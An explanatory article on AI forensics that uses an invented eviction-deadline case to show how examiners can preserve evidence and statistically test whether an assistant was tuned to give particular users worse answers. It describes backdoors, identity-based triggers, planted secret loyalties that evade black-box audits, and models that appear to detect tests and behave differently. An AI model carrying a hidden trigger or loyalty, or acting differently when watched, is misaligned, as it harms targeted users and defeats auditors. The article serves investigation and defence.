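# Detecting whether an AI model was tuned to harm particular users, and proving it in court

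## What an examiner has to show, and what a model's weights contain

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment of a word at a time. Companies build assistants on these models, and people ask the assistants for advice on law, money and health. A company can also train a model further for its own purposes. Someone could therefore train a model to answer most people properly and a chosen few badly. Those few would have trouble noticing, because each person sees only their own answers.

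Determining whether a model was tuned to harm particular users is part of AI forensics, a young field. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes it as the investigation of AI systems after an incident, with findings that must survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. Some real systems have already drawn suspicion. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain politically sensitive groups.

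In an invented case, a tenants' association says that a legal-advice assistant gives its members the wrong deadline for appealing an eviction. The law allows ten days, but the assistant gives members a deadline of thirty. Several of them filed on day twenty and lost their homes without a hearing. The association says the assistant gives other people the correct deadline. The company that runs the assistant hired a contractor, who took a public model that anyone can download and trained it further on legal questions and answers. The model inside the assistant is the suspect model, and the public one is the base model.

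### Five claims in one accusation

The association's complaint sounds like a single charge, but it contains five:

1. The model treats these users worse than others.
2. The cause lies in the model's weights, the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input into output.
3. A particular round of training put it there.
4. Someone intended it.
5. A named party did it.

Even if the association proves the worse treatment beyond doubt, the cause may lie outside the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun analyze an imaginary incident in which a financial firm's assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Their candidate causes include tampered training examples, a corrupted entry among the documents that the assistant looks up, malicious instructions slipped into its input and an update to the model. Several of these look alike from outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun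 also include the possibility that nobody attacked anything and a model working exactly as built gave a harmful answer. The tenants' assistant, for example, might fetch an outdated statute for the district where most members live.

Causes outside the weights can strongly affect a model's answers. Many assistants keep notes about their users and add them to each new conversation. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models 100 everyday questions, varying only those notes and leaving each model's weights unchanged. With neutral notes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out a critical piece of information in 16% of its answers. Adding one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers raised that to 64%. With the same line, the rates for the other four models were between 12% and 27%. Most of the incomplete answers gave no hint that anything was missing.

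If members still get the wrong deadline after the examiner removes the notes and the looked-up documents, the weights are producing it. But the base model may have had the flaw before the contractor trained it. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one of them richer in features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). Across four widely used models, that style tended to draw plainer and less formal replies. There is no reason to think anyone planned this. To blame a particular round of training, an examiner needs to know how the model would behave if that round had gone differently, which is the counterfactual question that *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) starts from.

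Even a firm answer would leave purpose open. Imagine that the contractor's examples included a batch of the association's old letters, written when the deadline really was thirty days. Training could tie the association's name to the number thirty without anyone wishing it, and an examiner would find a difference that affects only members, sits in the weights and dates from the contractor's work. Intent is the hardest of the five claims to prove. Authorship is a further matter again, because an employee, a supplier of training examples or the company itself could have introduced the material. (The evidence need not arrive in this order. Invoices may show who ran the training long before anyone can say why it went as it did.)

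Forensic scientists know the same trap from DNA. Gill, Hicks and colleagues, in *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, set out a ladder of questions: whose DNA this is, what body fluid it came from, what activity left it there, and whether an offence took place. "Mr A stabbed the victim" and "Mr A murdered the victim" stand on different rungs, since murder depends on intent. At every rung the expert compares two rival accounts by a likelihood ratio:

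LR = P(results | account A) / P(results | account B)

A likelihood ratio calculated for propositions at one level cannot be applied to those at the next level up. Gill and colleagues attribute two miscarriages of justice, the Jama and Adam Scott cases, to this mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to the tenants. Suppose members get the answer "thirty" in nearly every trial and other users almost never do. If the model treats members worse, these results may be thousands of times more probable than if it treats everyone alike. But "the weights cause it" and "a stored note causes it" predict the same results, so the ratio between them is about one and the trials give no reason to prefer either. The University of Dundee's *Offense level propositions* leaves the top rung to whoever decides the facts in court, and only rarely to the scientist.

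### Weights, activations and the text around them

A model handles text as numbers. It cuts the text into fragments, turns each fragment into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a simple layer, each unit (a "neuron") multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The w's are weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has a permanent record of them. The x's and the result a are activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. They are lost once the answer is finished unless someone records them. Usually one model serves everybody, so it uses the same w's for members and non-members. Any difference in how it treats the two groups must therefore come from differences in the x's.

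Training sets the weights. A program shows the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted it, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The contractor fine-tuned the model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

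A contractor can do this cheaply with an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. In the common LoRA (low-rank adaptation) method, the model uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are two narrow tables. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 16 hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. The contractor can keep the adapter in a separate file or add it into W, which leaves only the sums. Small adapters can still do harm. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used adapters of this width to plant a hidden allegiance to one politician in models of three sizes.

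A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's first message, such as an instruction to answer briefly as a legal adviser. The notes in Cahyono's experiment reached the models this way. A system prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights, so the operator can rewrite it in a minute and the weights will hold no trace of the old version. If the instruction to tell members "thirty days" were in the system prompt, an examiner who received only the weights would find nothing wrong with them.

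### Why nobody can look the rule up

In ordinary software, an examiner with the code could read the rule. Uber once ran a program to keep law enforcement officers and others out of its cars. According to Fortune (2017), which drew on the New York Times, the company tagged such a user with code that read "Greyball" and a string of numbers, and the app then showed that person fake cars or none at all. Portland's transportation bureau later counted 17 tagged accounts there, 16 of which belonged to government officials. In the tenants' case, the rule would be a single line of code telling the program to answer thirty if the user belongs to the association.

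A fine-tuned model contains no such line. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary models as dense networks in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to do many jobs. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts in its activations than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

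OpenAI trained small models with nearly all weights set to zero to make them easier to interpret, then looked for the circuit (the set of connections that does a given job) behind a very simple rule. In the programming language Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In one such model, an early layer detects the opening mark and its kind. A later layer finds that mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task when the circuit's few connections are deleted. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that circuits are roughly 16 times larger in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

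Reading weights one at a time works even less well. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short description of those places, and checked the description on fresh text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two specially trained sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The ordinary models were tiny, and a weight could pass only if one short description fit its role, so the result does not rule out explaining weights in groups. But it suggests that an expert would waste time searching for a single weight tied to tenants.

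### How a model can tell who the user is

Targeted behaviour is behaviour that changes when the input indicates a particular person, group or context, and its trigger is the feature of the input that switches it on. A model that treats the association's members differently must therefore be responding to some cue in the input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences that a language model makes about its user during a conversation. In its example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model has to predict the user's gender from that.

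Some cues are obvious, such as a member signing with a name that appears in the training examples or writing "our tenants' association told me to ask". Others come from a stored profile, which the member may never have seen.

A model can sometimes identify a writer from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text each time, with no web access or list of suspects, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This works for people whose writing was probably in the model's training data. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, identified the author of none of 91 stories by unknown writers. Most tenants would therefore be safe from being identified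 individually, but a group is easier to recognize. If members all paste from the association's template letter, its stock phrases are enough for a model to recognize them as members.

A speaker's voice carries information about their identity that a transcript drops. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) found that a speech model's activations can retain it.

A model's activations can carry information about the user without that information changing the answer. When Van Koevering and Field also tried sign-off names, activations encoded the gender of a name in much the same place as gendered style, but names had no effect on the replies, while style had a large and consistent effect. It is also easy to overstate the evidence that a model represents its users at all. Earlier researchers had trained probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from activations,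 to recover users' traits from conversations with the model Llama-2-Chat-13B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the probes scored 0.98 for age and 0.94 for gender, while a classifier given only the wording of the conversations scored 0.98 and 0.92. The model may well have represented its users, but the probes' scores cannot establish that.

### A trigger, an identity or a loyalty

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that stays inactive until its trigger appears. In the simplest kind, the trigger is a fixed string. If that string were the reference number on the association's letters, anyone who typed it, even a landlord, would get the answer thirty, and a member who left it out would get the correct ten.

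The trigger can instead be who the user seems to be. An address, a turn of phrase or a mention of the rent strike might each be enough, so no single string would account for all the wrong answers. Such a trigger can single out one person. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London reported two speech-recognition models that replaced the actor Judi Dench's words with a planted phrase. The first did so in 90.2% of previously unheard clips of Dench and 1.7% of clips of other speakers, and the second in 97.0% and 0%. With four other people as targets, the first model's hit rate was between 49.9% and 67.7%.

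A secret loyalty is a trained tendency to covertly advance the interests of one party, known in the literature as the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes non-disclosure to users, operators and auditors in the definition. An assistant that a landlords' federation openly ran under its own name would be partisan but not secretly loyal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts such models by how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour and how freely the model then chooses what to do. In Lamerton and Roger's models, a fairly narrow range of situations triggered it. The models pressed users to take extreme action on the politician's behalf only when those users already held extreme views that would serve the politician. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

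In the tenants' case, what an examiner should look for depends on this difference. A model loyal to one landlord might give that landlord's tenants a late deadline, draft feeble letters for them or recommend settlements that favor the landlord, depending on what they asked for. The harm to members would then be a by-product of the loyalty, and tests limited to deadlines would catch only a small part of it. A wrong deadline alone is equally consistent with a fixed trigger, a condition on identity and a loyalty. The landlord's name might not come up in any of the members' conversations.

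## Preserving the model and the records around it

While an expert studies the weights, the company might overwrite the stored note that produced the wrong deadline. An examiner therefore has to save everything that could have produced the answer before knowing what did.

### Eight places to look

Nobody who uses an assistant deals with the model alone. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, point out that even ChatGPT wraps its model in a web interface, checks on the input and processing of the output. Someone could make such a system treat the association's members differently in at least eight places:

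| Place | How members could end up with "thirty" | Record that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Training tied membership to the wrong number | The weight files, the base model and the contractor's training examples |
| Per-customer adapter | The server loads an extra adapter for accounts that signed up through the association | The adapter files, and a log of which adapter the server loaded for each request |
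| System prompt | The operator's instructions include a line about members | Every version of the prompt, with the time it went live |
| Stored memory or profile | A note on the account mentions the old deadline | A dated copy of the notes |
| Retrieved documents | The search returns an outdated statute for the members' district | A copy of the document store, and a log of the passages it returned |
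| Routing | Members' questions go to a different model | A log of which model answered each message |
| Output filter | A program alters the answer after the model has written it | The model's raw output, next to the text the member saw |
| Serving code | The software that runs the model has a bug, or a deliberate exception for members | The code's change history and the record of each release |

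A log of the complete text the model received with a member's question could settle three of these rows, because it would show whether the system prompt, the notes or the retrieved passages supplied the wrong number.

Companies already route customers to different models for ordinary reasons. OpenAI used automatic monitors to look for signs of hacking in requests to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and sent suspicious traffic to an older, less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the monitors may sometimes flag legitimate work and that request logs will show which model responded. In a later program, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model behind a given name can depend on the customer's approved access. Two customers could then send the same request to the same model name and get answers from different models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement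 quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025) that ChatGPT picks the model message by message. The log therefore has to cover every message, but outsiders may have no such log. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none disclosed in its responses which route a request had taken.

Faults in the serving code can repeatedly affect the same people without anyone intending it. In August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the share at 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using its programming tool, Claude Code, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return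 to the same wrong server. Some users therefore kept getting poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and an affected user could easily have felt targeted. Anthropic's privacy rules made the problem harder to trace because they limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported.

### A cause outside the weights

The best-known example of a system prompt going wrong involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political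 topic and had bypassed xAI's normal review. xAI did not name anyone or publish the altered text.

Outsiders had already guessed that someone was behind it. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. Chatbots' answers usually vary, but Grok's kept repeating nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response (Arab News, 2025). Her inference about Grok's behaviour was sound, but it could not show where the change had been made, because a company can also train a model to repeat itself. The public had only xAI's word for that. If xAI's account is right, Grok's weights held no trace of the change.

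Grok's replies had disappeared from X by Thursday, the day after they began, so anyone with screenshots held evidence that other people could no longer look up. Grok also generated an explanation that blamed "some rogue employee". An examiner should give that explanation very little weight, because a chatbot can generate a plausible story about its own prompt without any record of who edited it.

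xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, the company blamed an update to code upstream of the bot that had been active for 16 hours. It called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", NDTV reported. The faulty instructions included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. So the tenants' examiner should not settle for a prompt that the company has published or typed out for the occasion. The server's own log of what it sent to the model is much better evidence.

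### What each level of access allows

How much an examiner can save depends on what the holders hand over. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access.

With white-box access, the examiner has the weights, training examples and training settings. They can compare the weights with an earlier version, study activations and try to trace the behaviour to particular examples. This access can support a claim about cause, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such techniques give indications rather than automatic proof.

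Grey-box access covers the logs, system prompts, document stores and settings around the model. The examiner can match the logs to the harmful answers and replay old questions against the parts they control, which may clear some suspects and implicate others.

With black-box access, the examiner sees only inputs, outputs and timing, so they can show that a pattern of behaviour exists but usually cannot locate its cause. They may also need permission to test. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage it.

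In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's imaginary case of the financial assistant, three parties investigate the same harm. The model's provider traces the behaviour to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator confirms from outside that the assistant is harmful, but is left with low confidence because the provider has since updated the model. Nobody has yet tested this scheme for grading confidence across a set of real investigations.

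The tenants' association starts with black-box access. The company falls between the other two levels, because it runs the weights but the contractor may have kept the training examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect mixtures like this. The association has an unusual advantage because its expert can download the public base model, an important piece of white-box evidence, without asking anyone.

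### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most perishable evidence first, a practice that the internet guideline RFC 3227 describes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from most to least volatile:

1. The memory of the chips that run the model, including its activations.
2. The complete text that the model received.
3. Network traffic and calls to outside tools, while in transit.
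4. The working memory of the server's other software.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing.
6. The store of documents that the assistant looks up.
7. Records of the assistant's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. Weights and checkpoints (versions saved during training).
9. Training data and the history of how someone made the model.

For past conversations, the first four are probably gone unless the company was already recording them. An expert can recompute the activations almost exactly from the same weights and the same complete text, so losing them matters less than it might seem. The complete text can't be recomputed, and guessing at it could leave out a stored note that changed the answer.

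Dehghantanha and Homayoun's main point about this list is that the longer evidence lasts, the harder it is for the injured party to obtain. The short-lived evidence survives only if someone set up logging before the harm. The weights and training data last for years and are often the best evidence of a cause, but they usually stay with the provider. The injured party therefore has trouble getting either kind. A member can photograph a wrong answer on a phone, but the batch of training examples that might explain it is on the contractor's disk.

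The list ranks evidence by how fast it is lost in normal operation and doesn't account for people destroying it. A contractor can delete a folder of training examples in a second, and Staeves and colleagues caution that someone may have deliberately destroyed the traces from any stage. The association should therefore ask for the training examples on the first day, even though they come last on the list.

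### Tying the copy to the harm

When the company hands over its weights, the examiner runs the files through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters called a hash. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If experts on both sides compute the same hash, they are studying identical copies. The examiner signs and dates the hash, then keeps a log, called the chain of custody, of everyone who handles the copy, when, and why.

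The hashes should cover any adapter, the settings and the file that controls how the model splits text into fragments. Merging an adapter into the weights or rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash, sometimes with little effect on the answers, so a mismatch is not proof of tampering. Even while the company refuses to disclose the weights, it can immediately give their hash to a neutral party. If it produces the files a year later, anyone can use the hash to check that they are the same ones.

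But a hash taken in June cannot show which model was running in March, when a member asked about an appeal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing proof "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. A server could provide this by attaching to every answer a signed receipt containing hashes of the weights and the complete input. Without such a receipt or something similar, the company can reply that the experts examined the wrong model.

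A model's name may not identify the version a user was served. All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new models behind the name "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026. Those changes were public, so they were not "silent updates", a term Abraham and Bucknall reserve for changes that materially affect users without public disclosure. A silent update can involve a filter or a routing rule as well as weights. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety documents.

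Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible next fragments of text. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Not every company reveals these probabilities, and OpenAI does not for GPT-6 Astra. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the model's answers. It finds prompts for which a tiny change to the model greatly shifts the mix of answers, then sends them repeatedly, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method of its kind. The association could start such monitoring today to learn whether something changes during the dispute. The monitoring would not show what was running in March, and a new system prompt could trigger an alarm as easily as new weights could.

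Even with the right model, a replay may not give the same answer. Models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. A user can sometimes make the model repeat the same random choices by setting a number called a seed, but OpenAI warned in a 2023 guide that answers might occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and reported server configuration matched. Microsoft does not guarantee identical answers either. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

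One correct replay therefore proves little. If the model answers "thirty" in 30% of runs, a single replay has a 70% chance of giving the correct answer, ten days. The chance that ten independent replays are all correct is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The examiner should save the original settings and repeat each question many times.

With no attestation, the tenants' examiner has to use several records to show that the weights in hand are the ones the company ran. A backup from March with the same hash as those weights would be strong evidence, particularly if the release log lists no other model going live in between. If that model, given the complete text from the logs, also reproduces the wrong deadline for several members, the company will find it hard to argue that the experts have the wrong model.

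### The ordinary paperwork

Release logs and backups are conventional business records, which Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with. Their catalogue, the Forensic AI Life Cycle, covers seven stages, which they leave unordered because a trace from one stage may matter even if the suspected wrong took place in another.

- Governance and quality assurance leaves policies, design documents, audits, test results and backups.
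- Data acquisition leaves the raw data, access logs, negotiations and payments.
- Data preparation leaves half-processed data, the programs that processed it and traces of the people who labelled it.
- Model development leaves the finished model or adapter, checkpoints, the base model, training settings and bills for rented computers.
- Integration leaves prompt templates, input checks and output filters.
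- Deployment leaves packaged software, configuration files and hosting agreements.
- Use leaves conversations, stored memory, document databases, and usage and billing logs.

Staeves and colleagues also judged which questions investigators can answer with established techniques. Investigators can already find out whether someone swapped the model during deployment. To find alterations in training data, they need to adapt existing methods, because there is too much data to read. They need new methods to establish a model's intended purpose and capabilities from its files, and they can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether that behaviour was deliberate or accidental.

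They conclude that the model itself is often best left as a last resort, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank training data and weights among the most telling evidence. Leaving the model until last makes sense when deciding what to analyze first. If the company's tests gave members ten days on March 1 and a member first got thirty on March 9, the examiner can search eight days of changes without a theory of how the model works. But this is not a good reason to delay copying the weights, because the association must examine them, or at least run them in isolation, to show that they caused the harm.

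Staeves and colleagues have tested the catalogue on only one real investigation, into a crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Most of the 30 AI-related items in that case were policies, audits and other governance documents. Some of these, such as a seat-belt policy, would not exist for an AI legal assistant, and its examiner will depend more on logs.

Users' own files can also be valuable. In 2026 Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 saved session files from Claude Code, arguing that the tool had begun to edit code before researching the problem. Anthropic later traced users' complaints to a changed default setting, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt. InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in the audit, though the symptoms matched closely.

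### What the association should save

The association can preserve its members' own records now. For records held by others, it should send written preservation demands, which a court may later have to enforce. Members should avoid asking the assistant about the dispute from their own accounts, because it might store a new note and change the records the examiner needs to copy.

| Order | What to save | Holder | Why at this point |
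| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Full conversations, with account, date, time and exact wording | Members | The company can remove them, and members need nobody's permission to copy them |
| 2 | The complete text sent to the model, and its raw output | Company | Without logging, both vanish after each request, so the company must start recording now |
| 3 | Logs of requests, routing, adapters and filters | Company and its cloud host | Many systems delete old logs automatically |
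| 4 | Members' stored notes and profiles | Company | The next conversation may overwrite them |
| 5 | The document store, with earlier versions of the eviction rules | Company | A routine correction could erase the outdated statute |
| 6 | Training examples, settings, checkpoints and separate adapter files | Contractor | They last, but the contractor may clear them out when the job ends |
| 7 | System prompts, filter rules and serving code, with change histories | Company | New versions replace old ones, though the histories usually survive |
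| 8 | The deployed weights with their hashes, and backups from the dates of the wrong answers | Company and its cloud host | The files are stable until an update or the expiry of a backup |
| 9 | The exact version of the base model, with its hash | The public site that hosts it | The publisher could replace or withdraw it |
| 10 | Test reports, contracts, invoices, messages and billing records | Company, contractor and cloud host | Copies often exist in several places |

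## Testing whether the model treats the targeted users worse

An examiner can check whether the assistant treats members worse by asking it each question twice, once as a member and once as another user, and comparing the answers. In this matched-pair test, the two prompts differ only in who the user appears to be. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, so the association could run a version of it on the public assistant before the company hands anything over.

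### Changing only who is asking

A member might write, "I belong to the Eastside Tenants' Association. The court ruled against me on Monday. How long do I have to appeal my eviction?" In the matched prompt, the user belongs to the Eastside Gardening Club and everything else stays the same. Deleting the first sentence instead would make a worse comparison, because the prompts would also differ in length and in whether the user mentions belonging to a group.

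Testers who change the user described in a prompt can easily change other things by accident. In *What's in America's Code?*, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton studied whether AI models write worse software for the US government. One invented user was an engineer at a US defense contractor whose code had to meet named security standards, while the neutral user's description did not mention security. A model might write safer code for the contractor simply because of those security requirements. For some tests, Booz Allen therefore used a plainer prompt that mentioned only a US federal agency.

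In the tenants' case, varying the address would be risky because another district might have a different deadline, and the model would then be right to answer differently. The examiner should confirm that ten days is the correct answer to both prompts in every pair.

Control identities help narrow down what the model is responding to. The examiner could add members of a second tenants' association, members of a gardening club, a landlord and a user with no stated affiliation. If members of the second association get the wrong deadline just as often, the first association's name is not the trigger. If the gardeners do too, mentioning any club may be enough to cause the error.

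Members may also reveal their membership without noticing, so the examiner needs separate sets of pairs for the association's name, the phrasing of its template letter and the contents of a stored profile. Van Koevering and Field found that writing style changed models' replies but sign-off names did not, so a test that varied only names would have missed the effect.

Before the first run, the examiner should write down the number of pairs, the scoring rule and the planned analysis, and give a dated copy to someone neutral. The scoring rule has to cover answers that are hard to score, such as a refusal or "usually ten days, but sometimes thirty". Otherwise a scorer who expects members to fare worse can score every doubtful answer as worse treatment. For the same reason, someone else should remove all mentions of the association from the answers and shuffle the answers before the scorer sees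 them.

As with replays of old conversations, the examiner should run each prompt several times. The examiner should send the two prompts in a pair close together in time, in random order and from fresh accounts, so that an update or a stored note is unlikely to affect only one of them.

The prompts should also look like ordinary use, ideally close copies of questions that members have asked, because a model that detects a test could give everybody the right deadline during it and still give the targeted users a wrong one afterward. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI tested a new DeepSeek model in October 2026 and found that it often appeared to detect that it was being tested. Fangcun cautioned that the results might not fully reflect normal use.

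### What 400 pairs can establish

Suppose the examiner runs 400 pairs, and the gap turns out to be less dramatic than the association believed:

| | Other user's answer wrong | Other user's answer right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member's answer wrong | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Member's answer right | 10 | 330 | 340 |
| Total | 24 | 376 | 400 |

The assistant gives members the wrong deadline 15% of the time and other users 6% of the time, a difference of 9 percentage points. That difference comes entirely from the 56 pairs in which only one answer is wrong:

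difference = (46 − 10) / 400 = 0.09

standard error = √(46 + 10 − (46 − 10)²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.018

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the examiner repeated the test with new questions. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction from the measured difference gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.4 to 12.6 points.

A second calculation, McNemar's test, measures how unlikely the split would be if membership made no difference. Each of the 56 disagreements would then be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 46 to 10 would turn up about once in 800,000 tests.

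The association's lawyer could truthfully call this result a 150% increase. But the increase would also be 150% if the rates were 0.15% and 0.06%, so a court should hear both rates. The assistant also makes this mistake with other users, at a rate of 6%, so about 24 of the members' 60 wrong answers would be expected even if it treated everyone the same.

A smaller test might have been enough. With a gap this large, about 130 pairs give an 80% probability of a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. For a smaller gap of 3 points, with disagreements in 8% of pairs, the examiner would need about 700 pairs for the same probability.

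All these figures assume that the pairs are independent of each other, which they rarely are. Writing 400 different questions is tedious. A tester is more likely to write 20 templates and fill in different names and dates to get 20 pairs from each. If one template happens to contain a phrase that makes the model slip with members, most of its 20 pairs may show the same error. The formula treats them as 20 separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to one, so the interval comes out too narrow. A standard correction multiplies the standard error by

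√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree). With 20 pairs per template and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 2.6. The interval then runs from −0.2 to 18.2 points, which includes zero, so the test no longer rules out equal treatment. Forty templates with ten pairs each, at the same correlation, give 2.2 to 15.8.

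Repeated runs of a single prompt are also correlated, so five answers to one question shouldn't be counted as five independent samples. The examiner can avoid guessing the correlation by averaging the difference between targeted and other users within each template, then treating each template's average as one observation. Once each template has a few runs, writing new templates is usually better than adding more runs.

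### Less secure code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike ran a large test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike gave the model the same 50 programming tasks under different system prompts. The plain prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added whom the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.

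CrowdStrike downloaded the model and ran it directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could have affected the answers. Another language model rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst rated 85 of the programs by the same scheme, and measured against those ratings, the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain system prompt and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike wrote in its summary that politically sensitive topics raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities "by up to 50%". This is a rounded relative increase, since 27.2 is 43% more than 19. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

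Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 answers per configuration. The Tibet figure fits this, because 68 out of 250 is 27.2%, and the baseline would be 47 or 48 out of 250. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 16 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 3% of the time, which would normally count as significant.

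But CrowdStrike tried about 120 configurations besides the baseline. If none of them had any effect, about six would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.04%. The Tibet result falls far short of that threshold, which would have required about 83 vulnerable programs out of 250, or 33%.

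CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) made code significantly less secure, but describes no correction for the number of comparisons. The finding could still be right, since Bonferroni is a strict correction and it was easy to guess in advance that these groups would be the sensitive ones. A more powerful analysis would pool the answers from all the configurations that name such a group and compare them with answers from the same configurations without the group. That would be a single comparison with many more than 250 answers on each side.

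The baseline is also a problem, because the Tibet prompt added both a place and an industrial control system to the plain one, and the control system alone may affect the flaw rate. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests from September 2025, in which 22.8% of answers for industrial control systems (exactly 57 out of 250) contained flaws when the request named no group. If that figure comes from the same set of runs, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, with an interval from about −3 to 12. The test would then be too small to show that Tibet made any difference.

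The same report gives 42.1% for control systems run by the Islamic State, a much bigger jump. Western models refuse to help that group too, so the model may write worse code for any group condemned in its training text, not only those Beijing dislikes.

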